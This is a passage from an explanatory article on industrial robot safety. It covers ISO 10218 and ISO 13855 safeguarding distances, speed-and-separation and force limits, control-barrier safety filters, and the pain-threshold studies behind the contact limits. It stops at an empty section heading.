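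Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group that revised the robot standard, explains in Machine Design that a robot cell can use scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. But ISO lists machine features that can rule out relying on sensors alone, including a tendency to eject material, an erratic or very long stopping time, and an inability to stop partway through a cycle.

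#### Stops

The gate and the curtain each trigger an automatic *protective stop*. A person triggers an *emergency stop* with a single action, such as pressing a red button. The robot stops without assessing whether the person is right, which is useful when they notice a sign of danger that no sensor measures, such as smoke or a scream.

Where several machines work together, the ISO draft requires clearly defined stop zones, and it must be obvious which machines each emergency stop controls. Machines that are still running must not create a hazard in a zone that has been stopped so that somebody can work there. Loads that could fall when the power fails must be held or lowered safely, so a gripper must not drop a box onto an operator when the power goes off. Stops can still cause harm in a cell that meets these rules, as a later section discusses.

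#### Restart

After the operator clears the jam and leaves, the arm must not start just because the light curtain is clear again. Under ISO's general rule, the stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately gives a new command. The reset button must be out of reach of anyone inside the protected area, and the person pressing it must be able to see that area. The machine must also not restart automatically when power returns after a cut, if this could be dangerous.

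A person therefore judges whether the cell is empty, so the robot does not have to. But the person at the reset button may not see a colleague crouching behind a full pallet. The latest edition of ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024), the standard on where to position safeguards, requires additional measures against an unexpected restart wherever someone could be completely inside the protected space. One option is a sensor that detects people who remain inside. Without such a sensor, the designer must calculate how far a person inside could reach over, under, around or through the safeguards towards the reset button.

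### How far from the arm must a light curtain be?

A light curtain gives no protection if it stands so close to the arm that someone can walk through it and be hit before the arm stops. For many years, designers have calculated the minimum distance with a short formula:

S = KT + C

S is the distance from the light curtain to the nearest point where the arm could hurt someone. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the curtain detects the person until the danger has ended. C is how far part of the body can travel through the curtain before the curtain detects it.

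Suppose T is 0.5 seconds for the palletising cell, made up of 0.02 seconds for the curtain to respond, 0.03 for the controller and 0.45 for the arm to stop. A person walking at 1600 mm/s covers 800 mm in that time.

C depends on the curtain's *detection capability*, d, the size of the smallest object that it reliably detects. A smaller d means a finer curtain. The sensor maker Datalogic gives the older rule as C = 8(d − 14) mm for curtains with a d of up to 40 mm. A curtain with a d of 30 mm might miss the fingers of an outstretched hand, so C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The result is

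S = 1600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm.

The curtain must be at least 928 mm from the hazard. Under the older rule, designers first calculate S with a K of 2000 mm/s to allow for quick hand movements, which gives 1128 mm here. Because this is more than 500 mm, they may recalculate S with the walking speed, as long as S stays at or above 500 mm.

Designers can use this formula to work out how much earlier the stop has to begin, which is the backward step described in the previous section. The result holds only while the arm stops as quickly as it did when it was measured. Each extra tenth of a second in T adds 160 mm to S, so a curtain bolted to the floor at 928 mm would be too close if worn brakes raised T to 0.6 seconds.

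#### What the 2024 edition changed

*Orthogonal (right-angled) approach*, an online guide from another sensor maker, Leuze, gives the current formula as S = KT + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. The formula keeps the walking speed of 1600 mm/s for distances above 500 mm. D<sub>DS</sub>, the *reaching distance*, replaces C. It is the farthest a person could reach over, through or under the curtain before the curtain detects them. Z covers additional uncertainties, such as errors in a scanner's measurements.

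DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives a new formula for how far someone can reach through a curtain with a detection capability (d) between 40 and 55 mm. The reaching distance is now 12(d − 40) + 208 mm, whereas the older rule assumed a whole arm's length of 850 mm for any curtain coarser than 40 mm. At 40 mm the new formula gives 208 mm, the same as 8(d − 14), so the distance does not jump between the two formulas. The table shows the effect on the palletising cell, assuming that Z is zero, that nobody can reach farther over or under the curtain, and that the older rule still holds for the finest curtains.

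| Detection capability | S, older rule | S, 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 928 mm | 928 mm |
| 50 mm | 1650 mm | 1128 mm |
| 70 mm | 1650 mm | 1650 mm |

The distance of 928 mm therefore still holds under these assumptions, but S could rise to 2000 mm if the curtain is low enough for an operator to lean far over it. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf, a safety consultant at Leuze, gives 1200 mm as the greatest allowance for reaching over the curtain.

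Erdorf says that the previous edition did not really account for people reaching under the lowest beam. It allowed that beam to be up to 300 mm above the floor, which left room for an arm. The new edition requires a calculation for reaching under, and lowers the beam's normal height limit to 200 mm to keep people from crawling under it. It also limits the gap between beams to 400 mm so that people cannot climb through. With the highest beam at 900 mm, two beams are no longer enough to guard an entrance.

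Uncertainty about what a sensor can detect can also add a lot to S. In an example from DGUV, a camera system watches a three-dimensional zone around a robot, with a T of 0.3 seconds. If the system detects objects of 55 mm, S is 973 mm. At 70 mm, S is 1450 mm, because the system might miss an outstretched arm. Improving detection from 70 mm to 55 mm therefore saves nearly half a metre of floor, while improving it from 200 mm to 70 mm saves only 130 mm.

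The formula also assumes that people do not run, jump or fall, and the standard applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 928 mm in less than a quarter of a second, about half the time the arm needs to stop. ISO defends its speeds as proven in practice, and a factory can forbid running and keep its floors clear. But the curtain still protects someone who trips and falls through it less well than someone who walks in without thinking.

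### What the robot standard covers and leaves out

Distances like these protect people only if the robot does what the integrator expects, even after a fault. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 therefore has much more detail on *safety functions*, which are functions whose failure could immediately increase the risk to people. Examples are monitoring the arm's speed, checking that it stays still when stopped, and blocking a restart until somebody resets it. Nelson Shea says in Machine Design that the part of the standard covering the robot itself now requires more than 20 of them, up from just a few in 2011. She describes the main change as making explicit what careful readers could already infer from the old edition.

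One new requirement is that manufacturers must explain how to apply a robot arm's speed limit when its whole base is moving on a rail or other external axis. If a rail carries the arm at 1 metre per second and the arm swings its gripper in the same direction at 1 metre per second, the gripper passes people at 2 metres per second, twice the speed that a limit on the arm's own movement would account for.

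ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* reports that the revision also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements, and adds requirements for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity belongs in a safety standard because a software limit holds only while nobody tampers with it. If an intruder raises the arm's speed limit, the arm takes longer to stop, and the light curtain may then be too close to the arm.

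The standard's second part, which deals with the cell, has clauses on establishing restricted spaces, preventing people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space, and managing neighboring cells. It also has annexes on the places where people load parts by hand and where material enters and leaves. These openings are the hardest places to guard because the work requires something to pass through them. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) notes that guidance on manual loading used to be in a separate technical report.

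The standard's scope is narrower than its length of 223 pages might suggest. Besides leaving out household and medical robots and places open to the public, as the first section mentioned, ISO (2025) lists hazards that the standard does not cover even in an industrial cell. They include:

- loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal, acids and radiating materials
- the mobility of an arm mounted on a mobile platform or a driverless truck
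- explosive or nuclear environments.

These exclusions are part of the method, because each excluded case lacks a condition that the ordinary safeguards depend on. Halting the palletising arm is normally harmless because the boxes can be moved later, but an arm that halts while pouring molten metal may go on spilling it. A fence works because the hazard stays in one place, which is not true of an arm that drives around the building. Employers can train their operators and tell them not to run, but they can't do this with visitors' children. In Robbins's terms, the exclusions help to set the boundaries of the envelope.

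Foundries can still use robots under an exclusion, but complying with ISO 10218 does not show that a foundry has dealt with the molten metal. Its designers have to assess that hazard separately, using the general method of ISO 12100 and any standard for foundry equipment. Excluding the hazard is more honest than applying rules written for ordinary loads to molten steel, but it helps the foundry's workers only if somebody does the extra work. A buyer who sees only a certificate may not realise that any is needed.

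### Closing a whole floor

Mobility is one of the excluded hazards, but companies can still keep people away from mobile robots. OSHA describes industrial mobile robots as machines that travel to specified places on their own, mainly to transport things, and can detect and avoid obstacles. Companies can reserve a warehouse floor for these robots, so that they seldom need to avoid a person.

Amazon keeps people and robots apart in many of its warehouses. Low, flat robots slide under shelving units and carry them to workers at stations around the edge of a fenced floor. Workers go onto the floor only for tasks such as picking up fallen goods or attending to a broken robot. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that workers going in would mark the grid squares where they planned to work, and the route-planning software would send the robots around those squares. By then, Amazon had begun to replace this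 procedure with an electronic vest that robots can detect from a distance, so they slow down and avoid the wearer.

Marking out squares works much like closing a gate. The planner treats part of the floor as unavailable, so the robots don't have to recognise a person. But the worker may step outside the squares she marked, perhaps to reach an item that has rolled away. The vest avoids this problem because it moves with her, but it protects her only if she puts it on and it works. If she forgets it, she has to rely on the robots' ordinary obstacle detection.

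Open-pit mines with driverless haul trucks use a similar arrangement on a larger scale. They mark off an autonomous zone, control who may drive into it, and typically equip the other vehicles there to report their positions so that the system directing the trucks can keep the trucks away from them. Unlike a fence around a robot arm, which protects even people who don't know about it, this arrangement depends on the equipment in each driver's vehicle.

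## How are ethical choices turned into limits on a robot's movement?

In some workplaces there is no room for a fence, or a person and a robot arm have to work on the same pallet. The integrator then has to protect people by limiting how the arm moves, which means turning a judgement such as "production must not put operators in danger" into numbers that a controller can compare with sensor readings.

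### Costs and constraints

Many machines choose their movements by *optimal control*. The controller predicts what each available command would lead to, scores the results with a *cost function*, and picks the command with the lowest score. The cost function adds up the things the designers want less of, each multiplied by a weight. For a self-driving car, these might be straying from the planned path and turning the wheel sharply. A larger weight on sharp steering makes the ride smoother, but the car follows the path less closely. Designers can also add *constraints*, which rule out some commands whatever their score.

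Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, matched cost functions and constraints to two kinds of ethical theory. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and lets a large enough benefit make up for a harm. A constraint resembles an absolute duty, which forbids an action whatever it would achieve. They proposed that engineers write duties such as not hitting pedestrians as constraints and leave matters such as smooth steering as costs. The distinction applies as well to a robot arm as to the cars they wrote about.

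Suppose the palletising arm can run fast or slowly while an operator works beside it. Over a shift, running fast stacks 40 extra boxes but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the operator's arm. The designer counts each extra box as a gain of 1 point and a broken arm as a loss of 300,000, so the expected loss is 30 points and running fast scores 10 points higher than running slowly. The designer doesn't like this result and raises the penalty to 1,000,000. The expected loss is now 100 points, so running slowly scores higher. But in a busy week, running fast would stack 120 extra boxes per shift and score 20 points higher than running slowly, even though the operator would be in as much danger as before.

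If the designer instead writes a constraint, "run slowly whenever someone is beside the arm", the robot can't use the fast setting while someone is there, no matter how much output it would add.

According to Gerdes and Thornton, an enormous penalty can replace a strict limit only up to a point. When one weight is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which the penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God is so great that it outweighs every other consideration. A penalty high enough to work in the busiest week might also stop the arm whenever the estimated chance of injury rose slightly above zero, for example when someone walked past at the far end of the hall.

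Constraints are crude in a different way, because they treat everything within the limit as equally acceptable. A limit of 0.25 m/s does not make an arm slow to 0.1 m/s when a person is very close, unless the designer also adds a cost for speed. Constraints also don't make the robot do its task, such as stacking boxes. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that a robot could trivially avoid unsafe behavior by staying switched off. Controllers therefore usually combine the two, using constraints to exclude commands and costs to choose among the rest.

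If the constraints exclude every command, engineers call the problem *infeasible*. Gerdes and Thornton equate this with a dilemma, and note that each added constraint makes a dilemma more likely. They propose *soft constraints*, which normally hold but become very large penalties when the controller cannot satisfy every constraint at once. A car can then cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. In one of their simulations, a car with hard constraints at both lane boundaries stops permanently behind an obstacle, blocking the road. A robot arm that stands still seldom causes this kind of trouble, so its designers can keep the limits hard as long as they ensure that some permitted action always remains.

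### Taking down the fence

Suppose the firm removes the fence so that an operator can label boxes on the pallet while the arm is stacking. One way to protect her is *speed and separation monitoring*. A scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows the arm so that it stops before she can reach it. The calculation resembles the one for a light curtain, except that the arm may also be moving towards the person.

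*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the protective distance, S. With the allowances grouped together, the formula is

S = v<sub>h</sub>(T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>T<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + A.

Here v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed towards the arm and v<sub>r</sub> is the arm's speed towards the person. T<sub>r</sub> is the time the system takes to react, and T<sub>s</sub> is the time the arm then takes to stop. S<sub>s</sub> is the distance the arm covers while braking. A is the distance a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

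Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the allowances come to 0.2 metres. The arm moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The table compares this with the same arm moving at 0.25 m/s and braking equally hard.

| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.075 s |
| Person's travel | 0.640 m | 0.280 m |
| Arm's travel while reacting | 0.100 m | 0.025 m |
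| Arm's travel while braking | 0.150 m | 0.009 m |
| Allowances | 0.200 m | 0.200 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | about 0.51 m |

More than half of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's walking. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it can then stop sooner, which gives her less time to reach it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the current robot standard says every installation must have a reduced-speed function with a limit no higher than 0.25 m/s.

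The controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. At 0.8 metres, the arm may move at about 0.65 m/s. At 0.36 metres, the permitted speed falls to zero, because the person could cover 0.16 metres before the system reacted and the allowances account for the rest.

Choosing what speed to assume for the person is partly an ethical decision. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, an arm moving at 0.3 m/s then needs a protective distance of about 0.35 metres. Assuming that the person might move at 1.6 m/s raises this to about 0.53 metres. Whoever assumes the lower speed for the person gets a more productive robot but accepts that it may hit someone who lunges.

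Integrators have less freedom over the formula itself. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and reports that the separation formula, previously in a separate 2016 technical specification, is now in Annex L, a binding part of the standard. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition became a harmonised standard in the European Union on 7 September 2026, so EU law presumes that a machine complying with it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

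Keeping these distances slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compared two methods against a baseline in which the robot never slowed. Stopping the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of its table added 23% to production time. Adjusting its speed using a three-dimensional view of the workspace added an estimated 9%, although this system had no safety certification.

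Fitting the protective zone to how people actually use the cell can also make it less restrictive. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method that records where operators stand, builds a heatmap, and proposes a zone size that balances the robot's speed against the required distance. The system sends the proposal to the people who carry out the risk assessment rather than applying it to the robot automatically. This seems sensible, since a zone based on people's habits may not protect someone who suddenly reaches for a dropped tool.

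### How hard may the arm hit?

If the operator has her hands on the pallet for most of the shift, separation monitoring will keep the arm still for most of the shift. The alternative is *power and force limiting*, which permits contact but keeps the force and pressure of that contact below set limits. The arm may not slow down quickly enough after touching someone, so designers convert the force limit into a limit on the arm's speed before contact.

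Zanella and colleagues derive this speed from a simple model of a collision. The arm is a single mass, m<sub>R</sub>, moving at speed v. The body part it hits is a second mass, m<sub>H</sub>, initially at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. Both masses are *effective* masses, meaning the share of the arm and of the body that takes part in the impact.

As the tissue compresses, the arm slows and the body part speeds up. At maximum compression they move together at a speed v\*. Momentum is conserved, so

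v\* = m<sub>R</sub>v / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>).

The arm and the body part together now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before contact. The difference is

½m<sub>R</sub>v² − ½(m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>)v\*² = ½μv², where μ = m<sub>R</sub>m<sub>H</sub> / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>).

The quantity μ is called the *reduced mass*. The missing energy is stored in the tissue, and a spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

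½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk).

If F is the highest force the limits allow, v is the highest permitted contact speed, which is lower for a heavier arm or stiffer tissue. The 2016 specification reached the same formula by assuming that the collision is completely inelastic. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any rebound.

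For the palletising job, suppose the firm buys a light arm with 16 kg of moving parts, a 2 kg gripper and a 5 kg box. ISO's approximation for the effective mass is half the moving parts plus the whole load, which gives 15 kg. The 2016 specification treats the chest as a mass of 40 kg. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives its stiffness as 25 N/mm and its force limit as 140 newtons if the person is trapped. The limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief bump from which the person can recoil. The reduced mass is then about 10.9 kg, and

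v = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s.

At this speed, the model predicts that the chest would compress by about 11 mm.

ISO introduced these limits in its 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, where it said it expected the values to evolve. Hartmann and colleagues found that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 retains the values, and Zanella and colleagues say that it took over the methods unchanged. Unlike Annex L, Annex M is officially only informative, although the binding text refers to it.

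#### Trapped arms and sharp corners

The answer changes a great deal if the person cannot recoil. The pinned forearm from the first section is a good example. DGUV gives a forearm a stiffness of 40 N/mm and a limit of 160 newtons when trapped, or 320 for a brief bump, and Zanella and colleagues report an effective mass of 2 kg. The same 15 kg arm then has these limits:

| Situation | Force limit | Effective mass of forearm | Highest contact speed |
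|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move away | 320 N | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s |
| Trapped, 2016 method | 160 N | 2 kg | 0.60 m/s |
| Trapped, treated as immovable | 160 N | unlimited | 0.21 m/s |

The second and third rows differ because the 2016 method lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but still models the body part as if it could move away. Zanella and colleagues argue that a forearm held against a stack of boxes cannot move, so it must absorb all the robot arm's energy. They recommend treating the forearm's mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot arm's effective mass. In this example, the 2016 method permits almost three times the speed theirs does. Their reasoning seems physically sound, and an integrator who expects people to get trapped should probably use the lower speed.

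Pressure has its own limits, which matter most for edges and corners. DGUV sets a limit of 180 newtons per square centimetre for a trapped forearm muscle. If the corner of a box presses on only half a square centimetre, it reaches this limit at 90 newtons, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.12 m/s. The arm's manufacturer cannot know what boxes a customer will use it to handle. This is one reason ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in the 2025 standard and says only an application can be collaborative.

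If the controller can't detect which part of the body the arm might hit, its speed limit has to be safe for the most sensitive part, which is usually the face. For a small research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculated a worst-case limit of 0.15 m/s for a brief contact and 0.10 m/s if the person might be trapped. The arm could move more than ten times as fast if the system could rule out trapping and any contact except with a less sensitive area, such as the torso. The layout of the workspace can rule out some contacts without a camera. DGUV says that integrators should design the system to keep the arm away from people's heads, for example by restricting its range of movement.

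#### Whose speed counts?

The v in the formula is the speed of the arm relative to the body part, so someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the chest limit of 0.54 m/s. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain safe if a person suddenly ran into it while it was standing still. Limits on the arm cannot prevent such a collision, so they govern what the arm does but do not guarantee that nobody will get hurt. Gerdes and Thornton suggested a similar division of responsibility for cars. A car would have a duty not to start a collision, but no duty to sacrifice itself to prevent one that would not otherwise involve it.

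Separation monitoring and force limiting can also work together. In *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues let the arm move quickly while people are far away and slow it to the permitted contact speed as they approach. They limit its speed to d/T plus the contact speed, where d is the distance to the person and T is the arm's stopping time. If T is 0.4 seconds and the contact speed is 0.21 m/s, the arm may move at about 0.7 m/s when it is 0.2 metres from someone. The full separation formula would not let it move at all. The higher speed is acceptable if the person stays still, because the arm could stop in time, but their formula does not account for her moving towards the arm.

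### A layer that can overrule the planner

A limit protects people only if every movement stays within it. One way to ensure this is a *safety filter*, a separate layer of software between the planner and the motors. The filter passes on any planned movement that is within the limits. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest movement that is within them, or stops the robot if there is none. The planner can then optimize the movement for the job while the filter enforces the limits. Engineers can also replace the planner without rewriting the limits, which makes filters attractive for robots that run on learned AI models.

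Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which measures how much safety margin is left. In one dimension, let d be the distance between the arm and a person, and d<sub>min</sub> the smallest distance allowed. The margin is h = d − d<sub>min</sub>, and the filter permits only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If it starts at h<sub>0</sub>, it is still at least h<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−γt</sup> after t seconds. This is always positive, so the arm never crosses the limit.

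If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − d<sub>min</sub>). Suppose d<sub>min</sub> is 0.2 metres, γ is 2 per second, and the planner keeps outputting a speed of 0.6 m/s.

| Distance to person | Highest permitted speed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 1.0 m/s | Passes on 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | Reduces it to 0.4 m/s |
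| 0.2 m | 0 | Stops the arm |

The arm starts to slow well before it reaches the limit because the condition excludes movements that would leave it too little room to stop. A larger γ lets the arm approach faster and brake later.

If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, both of them reduce the margin, and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − d<sub>min</sub>) − 1.6. At 0.7 metres, v can be at most −0.6 m/s, so the arm must back away at 0.6 m/s or more. If a stack of boxes behind the arm blocks it, no movement meets the condition.

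The guarantee therefore depends on conditions outside the formula. The sensor has to measure the distance correctly and without much delay. The arm has to brake as hard as the filter assumes, even with a full load, and people have to approach no faster than the filter allows for. The controller also has to recalculate often enough, because the proof assumes continuous control, whereas a real controller holds each command until the next calculation. *Can I join you?* (2026), which uses such a filter to keep humanoid robots apart, therefore calls it "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior".

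#### A filter on a real arm

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter of this kind for speed and separation monitoring. They used a ceiling-mounted UR10e, a common industrial arm. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor double-checked the person's position. Every 2 milliseconds, the barrier function used the current distance between the person and the arm, and whether the person was speeding up or slowing down, to predict how close the two would get if the arm began an emergency stop. The margin was this predicted distance minus 0.25 metres.

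In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, researchers compared two versions of a controller with a conventional filter, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. All three controllers faced the same recorded human movements. With the researchers' settings, the ordinary formula requires about 1.5 metres of separation from an arm moving at 1 m/s, so an arm that shares its workspace with a person will often have to stop.

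| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional filter | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier function, kept near the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The fastest version shows how a constraint can have side effects. The controller had to keep its distance, but the constraint didn't specify how, so it made large evasive movements into the operator's workspace. Parma and colleagues fixed this with a second constraint that kept the arm close to its planned path. The resulting controller completed about 19 times as many laps as the conventional one. It still missed about 7% of its target points, which would be a problem for a palletising arm if it had to put down boxes at those points.

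Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on the real arm shows that the guarantee is conditional. When the person moved quickly towards the arm, the margin sometimes became negative. The arm was often already retreating by then, but at other times it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest compensating with a larger minimum distance, which would presumably reduce the number of extra laps.

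When no movement satisfies all the constraints, their controller drops the distance and path constraints and brakes as hard as the motors allow. The rules are ranked in advance, with standing still as the last resort. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles per second, the controller failed to finish its calculation in time and repeated its previous command. A single repeat is probably harmless, since an arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm in one cycle, but several in a row might not be. For comparison, IBF Solutions lists "PL d" as the default reliability for protective stops and reduced-speed functions, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

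### Distances and forces instead of interests

None of these controllers stores any information about people's interests. The palletising arm's controller might store a distance of 0.4 metres, a force limit of 280 newtons, and perhaps the label "chest". The people who chose the force limit were thinking about injuries, but the controller only compares numbers. It would apply the same limits to a shop-window dummy if the camera classified it as a person.

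Gerdes and Thornton recommend a similar substitution for cars, replacing a rule against harming people with a rule against colliding with them. The car then only has to classify what is in front of it, rather than predict injuries, which its sensors are poorly equipped to do. They accept that this will sometimes lead to a worse result overall, for instance when a car causes extensive property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

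Leaving out people's interests can also make a machine fairer. Gerdes and Thornton repeat an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car that cannot avoid a crash hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive. Wearing a helmet would then put a rider at greater risk of being hit. An arm that tried to minimize expected injury might swing closer to an operator in a padded jacket, but one with a fixed distance limit keeps the same minimum distance from everyone. Separate limits for the chest and the face bring in a little information about harm, but people set those limits beforehand, and the controller does not use them to trade one person's safety for another's. Parma and colleagues apply their constraint to each relevant pair of points on the arm and the body. If a second operator walked in, a controller built this way would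 have more constraints to satisfy, and would brake if it could not satisfy them all.

The disadvantage is that the controller cannot make exceptions for people who need them. An operator with a healing rib may find a bump at 0.54 m/s far more painful than her colleagues would, but the limit stays the same until she tells someone about the injury and that person lowers it. DGUV asks for the operating instructions to cover operators' health in relation to possible contact, so that the employer can consider it in the workplace risk assessment.

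## Who decides how much risk or pain the limits allow?

The operator with the healing rib works beside an arm whose force limit other people chose. They had to decide whether pain counts as harm, and how many workers may feel it. Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety means preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort, and whether a system can count as safe if it has a small chance of harming someone. Experiments can measure how much force causes pain, but they can't determine whether a firm may let a robot push a worker that hard.

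### Injury or pain?

In *How Safety Levels Are Decided for Cobots*, written for the gripper maker Robotiq, Owen-Hill (2019) explains that early drafts of ISO's 2016 specification set the contact limits at the onset of injury. The drafters later changed this to the onset of pain. ("Cobot" is short for collaborative robot.)

In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) cite early findings that causing bruising or swelling takes about three times as much force as causing slight pain. Because the permitted contact speed is proportional to the force limit, an arm limited only by injury could move about three times as fast as one limited by slight pain.

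Esben Østergaard of the robot maker Universal Robots told a conference in 2018 that the limits were "super-conservative, bordering on the ridiculous". Pain is subjective, and a person's emotional state can shift their pain threshold. Slow robots are also less useful, as The Robot Report noted in 2016, and a firm that finds a robot too slow may leave a person to do the heavy lifting. At the same conference, Jeff Burnstein of the industry association A3 said a supposedly safe robot had almost broken his hand. His story is a good reason to check that robots keep to their limits, but it doesn't show which limit is right, because a robot that nearly breaks a hand has probably exceeded even a looser limit.

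The better argument for the pain limit is that researchers know much less about where injury begins than about where pain begins. They can't injure large numbers of volunteers to find out, and Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people. As force rises, pain normally begins before injury, so a limit based on pain leaves a safety margin. In *Tabellen zu Sicherheitsfunktionen*, part of a robot manual, Universal Robots tells users that contact must not cause injury and that the study behind the pressure data measured the onset of pain.

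Pain also matters in itself. If the arm bumps an operator forty times a shift, she has a fair complaint even if she never bruises. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a compromise that sets the limit at either the pain threshold or the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise), depending on the risk of collision. This seems right if it means that everyday contact must not hurt, and that a collision that happens only after a rare fault may hurt but must not injure.

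### How researchers measured pain

The standard's pressure limits for trapped body parts come from a study at the University of Mainz. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, researchers there tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a small probe against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force until the person felt pain, while a film on the probe recorded the pressure. They measured each place three times in random order, according to the journal version, *Pressure pain thresholds*.

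Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the jaw muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the group felt pain at 9 newtons or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons and the corresponding range was 35 to 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements left 16 small bruises, so a force just strong enough to cause pain can occasionally cause injury.

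Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 of the 29 places. They left out the neck muscle because their physicians feared a blow might disrupt nerves that control vital functions. For slow pinching, an experimenter turned a crank to press a probe against the body, and the volunteer held a switch that made the probe spring back. For impacts, a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the volunteer a little faster each time until they said "stop". The researchers set the pain threshold halfway between the last painless blow and the first painful one. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles in advance.

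The tests produced about 29,000 observations and no injuries. The table gives the average thresholds for a blunt, foam-covered probe, with the standard deviation after each.

| Place | Slow pinching | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 48 ± 46 N | 72 ± 44 N |
| Breastbone | 65 ± 34 N | 91 ± 61 N |
| Tip of index finger | 123 ± 84 N | 306 ± 160 N |

The evidence for any one limit is weaker than the total of 112 people makes it look. Funding arrived irregularly, so the researchers tested five separate groups over several years, and no test included everyone. The figures for the temple come from about 20 people.

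The two laboratories also disagree about pressure. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), an earlier report on the same tests, describes repeating the Mainz method on a control group of 11 people. For a trapped jaw muscle, the Mainz data give a limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre, but the control group's data give 30. The forces in the two studies were much closer, so the difference may come from how each laboratory converted its film readings into peak pressures. Behrens and Pliske recommend their own values, which are mostly lower, and cite a South Korean study with similar results. Eleven people is a small sample for overturning a standard, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

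Researchers had to estimate the limits for the neck. The 2019 report multiplied the limits for the jaw muscle by 1.1, which gave 80 newtons for a blunt impact. The 2022 paper multiplied those for the temple by 1.2, which gave 110 newtons. The limit rose by more than a third, although no one had tested an impact on a neck.

In a newer study, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They left the limbs free to move, as they would be in most collisions at work. Using the same percentile as the standard, they calculated a thigh limit of 255 newtons for a wedge with a rounded edge and 311 newtons for a broad cylinder. Behrens and colleagues had arrived at a limit of 204 newtons with the thigh strapped in place, and the standard allows 440 newtons.

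Its limits for blunt impacts are therefore well above the forces at which most volunteers felt pain. Han and colleagues trace these limits to older literature on injury as well as pain. These high limits weaken Østergaard's complaint, because robots that keep to them already have much of the freedom he wanted. For example, the chest limit of 280 newtons allowed the palletising arm to move at 0.54 m/s. Under the 110-newton limit that Behrens and colleagues propose, it could move at only about 0.21 m/s.

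### Who feels pain at the limit?

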